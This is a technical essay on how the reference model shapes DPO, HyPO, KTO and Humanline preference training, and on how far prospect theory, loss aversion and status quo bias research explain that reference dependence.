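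Chen and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that widening the margins on stored pairs eventually damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. A model could rank every pair correctly and still write badly, and they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The evidence comes from a single small model and an automated judge. Still, it weakens the case for treating every uncorrected ranking as a defect, because trying to correct the last of them may do more harm than good.

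### Premature satisfaction

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* treats the weakening of the updates as the defect and calls it *premature satisfaction*. In its example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has reached −1. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but because its margin is 2 higher than the reference model's, the σ factor has dropped to 0.119. Without a reference model, the factor would depend only on the policy margin and would be 0.731, about six times as large.

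The example depends heavily on the choice of β. The paper's own controlled comparison used 0.01, and at that value the two factors are 0.495 and 0.502, a negligible difference. Premature satisfaction then requires much larger reference errors, which do occur. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found that the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, had a standard deviation of about 47. For a pair at −47, the factor when the ranking flips is 0.385 with β at 0.01, but only 0.009 with β at 0.1. The problem therefore goes from mild to serious as β increases across the range that developers use.

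A better reference model reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but leaves many. The paper on premature satisfaction counted them for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. The three versions were the pretrained model, an SFT model, and the SFT model after further training with SimPO, a reference-free objective. The stronger models had fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic under the SimPO model. The count used whole-response probabilities, so length again accounts for some of the pessimistic pairs.

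### Clipping the reference margin

The paper's remedy is Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which sets negative reference margins to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(m_\pi - \max\{0,\, m_{\mathrm{ref}}\}\big)\Big)$$

The loss is the same as DPO's on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. On pessimistic pairs, which the reference model ranks incorrectly, the loss doesn't use the reference model, so the σ factor stays above one half until the trained model ranks the pair correctly.

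Clipping also moves the optimum. Suppose the data in the earlier example, with a 75% majority for A and β at 1, includes the minority's votes as well as the majority's. With reference models that choose A 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, minimizing the HyPO loss produces models that choose A 68%, 75% and 95% of the time. The corresponding figures for DPO are 25%, 75% and 96%. Clipping therefore removes most of the reference model's influence when it favors the minority's choice, but very little when it favors the majority's.

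The paper states that β is the reciprocal of the KL penalty's weight. This contradicts its own formula for the optimal policy and departs from the usual convention, in which β is the weight itself. The error does not affect the clipping.

In the main tests, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of user instructions. The table shows win rates adjusted for answer length, because automated judges tend to favor long answers.

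| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but the full recipe makes two changes besides clipping. It uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference, and it adds 10 to the margin required of every pair. With clipping alone, Llama-3-Base scored 28.8%, which is below SimPO's 30.7%. Clipping alone therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points that the full recipe gained over DPO.

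Clipping alone also raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, though about 40% of the rankings were still wrong. DPO with an added SFT loss on the preferred responses, a simpler way to raise their probabilities, reached only 56.3%. With clipping, the responses improved along with the rankings, unlike in the later stages of Chen and colleagues' Pythia run.

The full recipe may weaken other abilities. It lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, from 74.8% to 70.3%, while DPO lowered it to 73.5%. The model's average over six general benchmarks still rose, though slightly less than with DPO.

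HyPO also depends on reliable labels. If a label is wrong and the reference model disagrees with it, standard DPO slows down once the policy has moved some way towards the bad response. The paper acknowledges that clipping removes this protection.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only under a condition?

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about pessimistic pairs. The DPO derivation is supposed to show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds only if the best RLHF policy ranks every pair correctly, which requires

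$$m_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the data. When a pair fails the condition, they say, the two methods optimise fundamentally different objectives. RLHF settles on a policy that ranks the pair wrongly, as the best compromise between reward and the KL penalty, while DPO goes on trying to widen the margin.

The derivation of DPO does not need this condition. It replaces the reward difference with $\beta(m_{\pi^*} - m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which holds whether the optimal policy's margin is positive or negative. The Bradley-Terry model requires the preferred response to have the higher reward, so the optimal margin must exceed the reference margin but not necessarily zero. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds for either sign, and base their argument on the optima instead.

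Whether the optima differ depends on the labels. In the example with a 10:90 reference, a 75% majority for A and β at 1, the best RLHF policy gives A only 25% of the time, so the pair fails the condition. If the data contain the raters' choices in their true proportions, the DPO loss is also lowest at 25%, so both methods rank the pair wrongly.

If A wins in every label, the DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probability of A approaches 100%. This also happens with a 50:50 reference, which meets the condition. With that reference, the best RLHF policy under the true reward produces A 75% of the time, while DPO on one-sided labels still moves toward 100%. The one-sided labels cause this difference, whether or not the reference meets the condition. The comparison is also uneven, because RLHF uses the true reward and DPO uses only the labels. A reward model trained on the same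 labels would have a similar problem, since its loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards it assigns to the two responses grows.

The published proof has gaps at the same points. To show that the optima differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues take the best RLHF policy, slightly widen its margin on the pair that violates the condition, and note that the DPO loss falls. That calculation doesn't use the violation, so it works equally well on a pair that satisfies the condition. In the other half of the proof, they treat the best RLHF policy as a stationary point of the DPO loss, where the gradient is zero. The gradient at that policy is zero when the labels appear in their true proportions, whatever the sign of the margin, but not when the labels are one-sided.

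Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if labels occur in their true proportions, DPO finds the RLHF policy whenever some setting of the model's weights has an implied reward equal to the true one. This result doesn't depend on the sign of the reference margin. The two methods can produce different policies when no setting of the weights fits the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues consider this typical, since a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses.

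Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a third of the probability, and the policy has a single parameter, which can make X more probable only by making Y less probable. If almost all the comparisons are between X and Z, DPO makes X more probable, because raters usually prefer X to Z. This makes Y, the best response, less probable, and the average reward drops below the reference model's, which cannot happen with exact RLHF. DPO and RLHF therefore produce different policies even though every reference margin is zero and every pair satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition.

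The conditional-equivalence argument holds only as an account of slow training. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin is better than the reference model's but still negative, and argue that DPO can become trapped there. But with one-sided labels, an unrestricted policy has no resting point in that region, because every update on a pair raises its margin. The updates only get smaller, which is the same problem as premature satisfaction, and a developer who stops at the lowest validation loss will leave many pairs in the region. When a pair fails the condition strictly, the best RLHF policy is also in that region, so being there does not in itself show that DPO has departed from RLHF.

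Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs fail their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. In their estimate, the reward adds an average of only 0.20 to the optimal margin. This is so small compared with the spread of 47 in the reference margins that the 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs that are pessimistic. A contribution of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that raters would split 50.5% to 49.5%. Real preferences are rarely that even, so the reward scores are probably on a different scale. If majorities of 90% were typical, the reward would contribute 22, and the share of failing pairs would be nearer 28%, assuming that reference margins are roughly normally distributed.

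### Rewarding the margin directly

The fix that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds the average policy margin on the training pairs to the RLHF objective, with a weight γ. Their derivation turns this into a DPO loss with a handicap, so that the policy has to beat the reference margin by more before the updates weaken:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(m_\pi - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

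This formula cannot work as written on whole responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. With γ at 0.25, as in the experiments, the handicap would exceed 10²⁹ and the σ factor would be 1 for every pair. This would in effect remove the weight from the DPO gradient, and when Rafailov and colleagues tried removing it, the model broke down. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities, such as averages per token.

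Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. The gap was wider on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where the method scored 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. Its 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. The DPO baseline is also weak. The HyPO paper reports 40.9% on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO from the same starting model, well above all three scores on that benchmark here.

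In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse. They fine-tuned it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, which raised the share of pessimistic pairs to between 53% and 60%. They then ran both methods on the rest of the dataset.

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
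| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The corrupted model supplied both the starting weights and the reference, so the test can't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad start. But both methods started from the same weights, and the constrained one recovered much more. During training, the share of pairs in the "undesirable" region rose under both methods. It then fell quickly under the constrained method, while many pairs stayed there under DPO. This fits the slow-update explanation. The corruption still lowered the constrained method's score, which was 34.0% with the original reference under the same judge, GPT-4.1.

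Yang and colleagues also tried clipping negative reference margins to zero, the central idea of HyPO. Clipping scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their own method. They compared only those two, so the result does not show whether clipping improved on DPO.

A stricter variant has also been proposed but not yet tested. It requires the policy to prefer the labelled winner by a minimum margin on every pair. No policy could meet this requirement on a dataset where raters genuinely disagree, because it cannot rank A above B for one rater and B above A for another on the same prompt.

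## Is this the reference dependence that prospect theory describes?

DPO's reference dependence only partly matches the kind prospect theory describes. Both count gains and losses from a starting point, and in both a further gain matters less after a large one. But prospect theory is best known for loss aversion, the claim that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and the training method built most directly on the theory leaves loss aversion out by default. Prospect theory also deals with gains and losses of something a person cares about, such as money, whereas in preference training a response gains or loses probability, which raters never see.

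### A bonus that changes the choice

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked one group of people to imagine that they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income. They then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing, and 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined being given 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% took the gamble.

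Both problems offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Expected utility theory, the standard account at the time, assumes that people value their final wealth, so it predicts the same choice in both. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes in wealth, measured from a reference point that is usually what they already have.

They proposed a value function with a particular shape. It is zero at the reference point and flattens with distance in both directions (*diminishing sensitivity*), so the difference between gaining 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it a formula:

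$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

They estimated the two parameters from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, a gain of \$100 is worth about 58 units and a loss of \$100 is worth about −129. This roughly fits the students' choices on mixed bets, where the typical student wanted a possible gain of \$202 to accept an even chance of losing \$100.

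Loss aversion also applies when nothing is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) used it to explain why a change of reference point often reverses a preference between goods. Suppose job X pays 1.5 units more than job Y, job Y offers 1 unit more free time, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. For a person in job Y, switching means a gain of 1.5 and a loss worth 2.25. For a person in job X, it means a gain of 1 and a loss worth about 3.4. Both stay where they are, so two people with identical tastes can disagree about which job is better.

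### How well loss aversion has held up

The 1979 paper offered little direct evidence for loss aversion. None of its numbered problems mixes a possible gain with a possible loss. Kahneman and Tversky simply stated that most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same sum.

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker reviewed the later evidence and argued that it does not show that losses outweigh gains in general. They favour the view that the balance depends on context. Jason Collins, a blogger sceptical about much of behavioural science, writes in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption* that their stronger claims did not persuade him.

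Two large projects have since mostly supported the theory. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results on 94% of the items, with somewhat smaller effects. Because those problems contain no mixed bets, this supports reference dependence and the theory's treatment of probability more than loss aversion. A meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. That average is hard to reconcile with the view that losses carry no extra weight overall, though their weight could still differ greatly between settings.

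### When expectations set the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky allowed for reference points other than current wealth. A tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss if the employee expected the full amount. An entrepreneur who does better than competitors in a slump may count a small loss as a gain.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, made these exceptions the general rule by defining the reference point as what a person rationally expected in the recent past. People who expect an improvement that doesn't arrive therefore feel a loss, even if they are no worse off than before, according to a working version of the paper quoted in Decision Science News' *Modeling Preferences That Respect Reference Points*. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* also predicts that workers are less likely to keep working if they have earned more than they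 expected so far that day, but more likely to if they expected high earnings.

An expectation is often a spread of possibilities, so the model lets the reference point be a whole distribution. Lecture slides by Sarver (2024) write the value of an outcome distribution $F$ against a reference distribution $G$ as

$$U(F\mid G) = \iint u(c\mid r)\, dG(r)\, dF(c)$$

where $u(c\mid r)$ is the value of getting $c$ when the reference level is $r$. Each outcome is compared with every outcome that might have happened, and the results are averaged. Take a person who receives \$50 after expecting \$0 or \$100 with equal probability. The \$50 is a gain against \$0 and a loss against \$100. If losses count 2.25 times and values are otherwise proportional to money, the average gain or loss is −31. Compared with the mean expectation of \$50, it would be zero.

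Kőszegi and Rabin also keep ordinary "consumption utility", the value of the outcome itself, and derive gains and losses from it. In their model, a reference point adds to a person's reasons for choosing without replacing them.

### What makes a loss "human-aware"

Ethayarajh and colleagues brought prospect theory into preference training. They argued that DPO and PPO work well partly because their losses already contain a model of how people value outcomes, and they defined a family of such losses, *human-aware losses*. A member of the family assigns each response a value of

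$$v\Big(\hat r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[\hat r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implied reward and $Q$ is a distribution over comparison responses. The function $v$ must never decrease and must be concave for gains, so it cannot get steeper as gains grow. The loss averages the values of $v$ over the feedback data, with a plus or minus sign for each response, and adds a constant.

The formula contains two comparisons, one inside the other. The reference model sets the zero of the implied reward. The formula then subtracts the average implied reward under $Q$, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call the reference point. In DPO, $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected response, so the preferred response counts as a gain when its implied reward is higher than that of the rejected response. DPO's value function is $\log\sigma$.

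The definition does not require loss aversion, or that $v$ flatten as losses grow. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out the second condition because a minority of people in the original experiments avoided risk with losses as well as with gains. Under this definition, a loss function can be "human-aware" while lacking two of the features that made prospect theory distinctive.

PPO's usual loss also qualifies, though the argument is looser. PPO compares the policy with the previous step's policy rather than with the SFT model, and limits how much credit a response can get from a large change in probability. The proof fits this into the definition by using an inferred policy and reference distribution that would produce the required values, though they are not unique.

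Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being human-aware matters by comparing two human-aware methods, DPO and an offline form of PPO, with two methods that are not. Conditional SFT trains on responses tagged as good or bad and then prompts the model for good ones, while SLiC trains for a minimum policy margin without using a reference margin. On models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, the human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion upwards. The offline PPO used rewards of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones instead of learned rewards, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest.

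These results show that the form of a loss can matter as much as the information in the rewards, but they leave open whether psychology is the reason. The four methods differ in many respects, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two classes this diverse cannot give a clear answer.

### KTO step by step

Ethayarajh and colleagues then built a loss directly from the prospect-theory value function, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Each training example is a single response labelled desirable or undesirable, so the labels can come from a thumbs-up button. A preference pair becomes two examples, the preferred response as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable.

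For each example, KTO computes the implied reward as DPO does. It then subtracts a reference point based on how far the policy as a whole has moved:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Multiplied by β, this divergence is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. A response counts as a gain only if its implied reward exceeds that average. The value of the example is

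$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$, depending on the label. The logistic function σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. Both are S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ take the place of λ.

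When training starts from the reference model, every implied reward is zero and so is $z_0$. With both weights at 1, every example has a value of 0.5. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of a desirable response by 10. If the policy has otherwise hardly changed, the value of that response rises to σ(1), or 0.73. If the policy's typical response has also gained 10, then $z_0$ is 10 and the value is back at 0.5. A crude change that raises the probability of a good response but shifts everything else as much therefore does not increase that response's value. KTO does not backpropagate through $z_0$, so it does not directly lower the divergence. The reference point only controls how strongly each example still affects the policy.

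Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. The prompts' own responses would be a poor sample because annotators often chose them as especially good or bad. If the reference model has already been trained with SFT on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero and developers can skip computing it.

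KTO's reference point, $z_0$, resembles an expectation more than a status quo, since it follows what the policy currently produces. It still differs from Kőszegi and Rabin's. They compare an outcome with every possibility a person had in mind and then average the comparisons, whereas KTO averages first and compares once. Their reference point also comes from a person's beliefs, while $z_0$ comes from the policy's probabilities.

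### KTO against DPO, and against itself

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with KTO and DPO on the same data at the usual learning rate for DPO, although KTO generally works best at 2 to 10 times that rate. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4. When they skipped SFT and started from the pretrained model, KTO significantly outperformed DPO on Llama-7B and Llama-30B, but the two did not differ significantly on the smaller Pythia models.

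The difference between KTO and DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. Both compared answers from 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with the responses in the dataset. With human judges, the win rate was 72.9% for KTO and 62.1% for DPO, a significant difference on 214 comparisons each. With GPT-4, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

The ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, test the analogy better. Each trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-SFT, for one pass through UltraFeedback. In the table, BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the average covers six benchmarks.

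| Version | GSM8K | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| KTO with DPO's value function, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a straight line for $v$ ("risk-neutral") | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |
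| KTO, desirable examples at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 | not given |
| KTO, desirable examples at double weight | 43.0 | 45.3 | not given |

Removing $z_0$ lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Removing the reference model lowered them slightly less on average, but that version used a tuned weight of 1.75 on desirable examples, and nearby weights lowered its scores by several points. Changing the shape of the value function did more damage than either removal. With $\log\sigma$ as the value function, KTO lost most of its lead over DPO, and with a linear one its BBH score collapsed.

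KTO's advantage over DPO in these tests therefore seems to come mainly from the S-shape. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a statistical explanation as well as a psychological one. As an implied reward becomes extreme in either direction, KTO's update tends to zero, so training soon has little effect on a "desirable" response that the policy keeps making less likely. This is correct if someone mislabelled the response, but KTO underfits if the response is merely hard to learn. The S-shape would therefore help on noisy data even if people didn't value outcomes as prospect theory describes.

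The evidence is also limited because the ablations use one model and one dataset, and the scores have no error bars. KTO also did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

### Humanline and perceived probability

KTO leaves out a second part of prospect theory, which is that people do not weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains, people weight a 1% chance as about 5.5%, a 50% chance as about 42%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this weighting out because people never see a language model's full distribution.

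In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore prospect theory's distortion of probabilities. They wanted to explain why online training, on responses that the current policy generates, usually beats offline training on stored responses. They argue that people judge a model by a distorted impression of what it is likely to produce, so the training examples should follow that distorted distribution. They prove that if the distribution of the examples is close enough to the distorted one, the utility computed from the examples will be close to the utility that people perceive. They also argue that responses from the current policy come closer than stored ones. Here they assume that people distort the probabilities of a chatbot's responses in the same way as the odds of a money gamble. They state this assumption openly and say that testing it over so many possible responses would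 be intractable.

They also prove that PPO's clipping, which ignores changes in a token's probability beyond a set range, is a special case of a sampling rule derived from the distortion. The rule accepts or rejects tokens at random. In the version that matches human perception, one parameter of the random draw is fixed at 1 and the other lies between 0 and 1. To recover clipping, they let both parameters grow without limit until the randomness disappears. Both are then far from the values that match human perception, so the link between clipping and perception is weaker than it sounds.

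The practical method makes two changes to any loss with a reference model. *Humanline syncing* replaces the reference model every *k* steps with a copy of the policy from just before the latest update. *Humanline clipping* limits the ratio of each token's probabilities under the two models to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it.

Liu and colleagues applied the changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

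| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

The humanline versions closed the gap on this measure, and humanline GRPO trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. The results were less uniform without the length adjustment. KTO's win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, partly because the humanline model wrote shorter answers. Online training reached 19.5%. The quality of the stored responses also mattered. On Gemma-2-27B, humanline DPO reached 67.5% with responses from Gemma-2-9B, about the same as online training, but 56.3% with responses from Llama-3-8B.

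Most of the improvement came from syncing, though syncing alone did not match online training. Models trained with clipping alone were no better than those trained with ordinary offline training. Syncing moves the reference point without distorting any probabilities. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy changes, which is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's remarks on adapting to new circumstances than to their weighting function.

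The method also worked on school-competition mathematics, where a program scored the answers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and generated new responses 64 times less often than usual. With responses generated this rarely, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse, while the humanline version matched fully online training at 59.3% accuracy. Syncing at every step made training collapse, so they synced every 12 to 24 steps. They suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in language. But no person judged the answers, so a simpler explanation is that the changes make training on old data more stable. The experiments show that humanline training works, but not whether this is because of how people perceive probability.

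Inferring a theory of human choice from a loss's success calls for similar caution. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO's mathematics to a broad class of choice models and proves that any valid combination of reward formula and loss is compatible with any model in the class. The class generalises Bradley-Terry and is not a version of prospect theory, but the proof shows that one successful loss can fit many accounts of how raters choose.

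### Where the formulas agree

The bonus problems have a direct counterpart in DPO, where the same final policy can have a different loss if its starting point, the reference model, is different. Suppose the policy margin on a pair is 1 and β is 1. If the reference model's margin is −1, the policy has gained 2 and its loss is 0.13. If the reference model's margin is 3, the policy has lost 2 and its loss is 2.13.

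In both people and training, the reference point matters only because the value function bends, and this is the closest mathematical link between prospect theory and preference training. If value were a straight line, moving the reference point would raise or lower the value of every option equally, and nobody would choose differently. Likewise, in KTO's risk-neutral version, every example keeps the same weight however far the policy has moved, so the reference model disappears from the gradient.

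The value functions bend differently. The table shows the slope of each, and hence the strength of an update, at several distances from the reference point.

| Distance from the reference point | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO ($\log\sigma$) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KTO (σ, both weights at 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

DPO has diminishing sensitivity to gains, which weakens its updates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Its sensitivity to losses increases, so the update gets stronger as a pair gets worse. KTO's curve flattens in both directions, as prospect theory's does, but far more sharply. With α at 0.88, prospect theory's value function is still 58% as steep at \$100 as at \$1. The slope of KTO's curve falls by a factor of about 5,500 over a hundredfold range from 0.1 to 10. A person with KTO's value function would care little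 about further gains after a moderate one.

### Loss aversion is missing or different

KTO sets $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to 1 by default, so gains and losses of the same size count equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when the total weight on desirable examples was between 1 and 1.5 times that on undesirable ones, so their tuning favoured gains. They suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones, and that giving undesirable examples more weight might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. Halving the weight on desirable examples makes undesirable ones count twice as much, which is close to the human λ of about 2. This lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

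Even unequal weights would not quite be loss aversion. KTO sets its weights by a response's label, regardless of whether the response is above or below the reference point. Training also aims to lower the implied reward of undesirable responses, so KTO's value rises as that reward falls, whereas in prospect theory a loss always lowers value. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weights that change with the sign of the gain, but they do not test them.

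DPO does treat losses and gains unequally, because of the shape of $\log\sigma$. A gain of 2 raises the value by 0.57 and a loss of 2 lowers it by 1.43, a ratio of 2.5, which happens to be close to the human figure of 2.25. But DPO's ratio grows with the size of the change, from 1.05 for a change of 0.1 to 6.3 for a change of 5, while the ratio in Tversky and Kahneman's formula is the same at every size. DPO's curve is also smooth at the reference point, whereas the human one has a kink there.

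### The KL penalty is a cost of moving

The analogy is weakest for standard RLHF. Its reward model scores a response without using the reference model, so the score has no reference point. The reference model enters through the KL penalty, which lowers the objective for any departure from that model, even one that everybody would call an improvement, whereas in prospect theory a move to a better position is a gain.

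The penalty also differs from loss aversion close to the starting point. If the reference model splits two responses 50:50, the penalty is 0.0002β for moving to 51:49 and 0.02β for moving to 60:40, so a move ten times as large incurs about a hundred times the penalty. Because the penalty on very small moves is so slight, RLHF's best policy shifts whenever the two rewards differ at all, though it stays close to its starting point when they differ little. Loss aversion can keep people exactly where they are, because the kink gives even a small loss its full extra weight. Both workers in the example of the two jobs stayed where they were, and a slightly better offer would not have changed that.

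Prospect theory and DPO's loss both ignore the position from which a change starts, but the omission is more serious in DPO. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that, strictly, the value of a change also depends on that position, but they left it out because it usually makes little difference to choices over money. In DPO, a pair that the model still ranks wrongly can have the same loss as one it ranked correctly from the start.

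### What raters compare a response with

In a prospect-theory experiment, the person who chooses also has the reference point, whereas in preference training the choices come from raters and the reference point is a model in the training formula. Nothing ensures that this model matches the raters' own reference points. A rater sees one or two texts, so they cannot tell whether a response has become ten times as probable since SFT, and would have no reason to care. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves consider it almost certain that people value text differently from monetary gambles.

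A rater's own reference point could be the other response on the screen, the last few answers they read, or the chatbot they use at home. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, the reference point is what the rater expected to see. A rater who is used to a strong assistant might then count a mediocre answer as a loss, even though it is better than anything the SFT model would have written.

The mismatch probably matters more for KTO than for DPO. When a rater compares two responses, higher expectations lower the rater's opinion of both, and the better one usually still wins. But when raters give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as they get used to better answers, they could label a response desirable in January and an equally good one undesirable in June. KTO would train on both labels as if the standard had stayed the same.

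## What does research on status quo bias add?

People often keep an option because it is the current one or the default, even when changing would take no money or effort. Economists have measured this tendency in experiments and in records of real choices, but they disagree about its cause. Loss aversion, switching costs and limited information can all produce it, and only some of these make keeping the status quo an error. In one model of limited information, a person's choice probabilities follow the same formula as the best policy under the KL penalty. However, the person in that model chooses their default probabilities, whereas a developer fixes the reference model before training.

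### The same options with and without a status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the status quo versions, the student instead inherits a portfolio with much of it already invested in one of the four, and is told that the taxes and fees for changing it are insignificant. Each student answered only one version.

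When the portfolio already contained municipal bonds, 47% of students chose them, compared with 32% in the neutral version and 21% when the portfolio contained something else. The percentages followed the same order for 46 of the 66 options in the questionnaire.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with a straight line. If a share $n$ of students choose an option in the neutral version, about $0.17 + 0.83n$ choose it when it is the status quo. The same pattern would arise if 17% of people always kept the status quo and the other 83% ignored the label. If half choose an option in the neutral version, about 59% would choose it as the status quo.

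A reference model instead multiplies the odds of each response. The published counts for the four-option questions fit that pattern better than they fit the line. The table groups the 24 options by how popular they were in the neutral version.

| Neutral share | Options | Average neutral share | Average share as status quo | Share predicted by the line | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
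| Under 10% | 5 | 7% | 14% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 10% to 35% | 13 | 22% | 36% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Over 35% | 6 | 47% | 67% | 56% | 2.3 |

In the two-option questions, though, the label raised the odds of unpopular options much more than those of popular ones, as the line predicts. Most versions went to only a few dozen students each, so the counts are too small to show which rule people follow.

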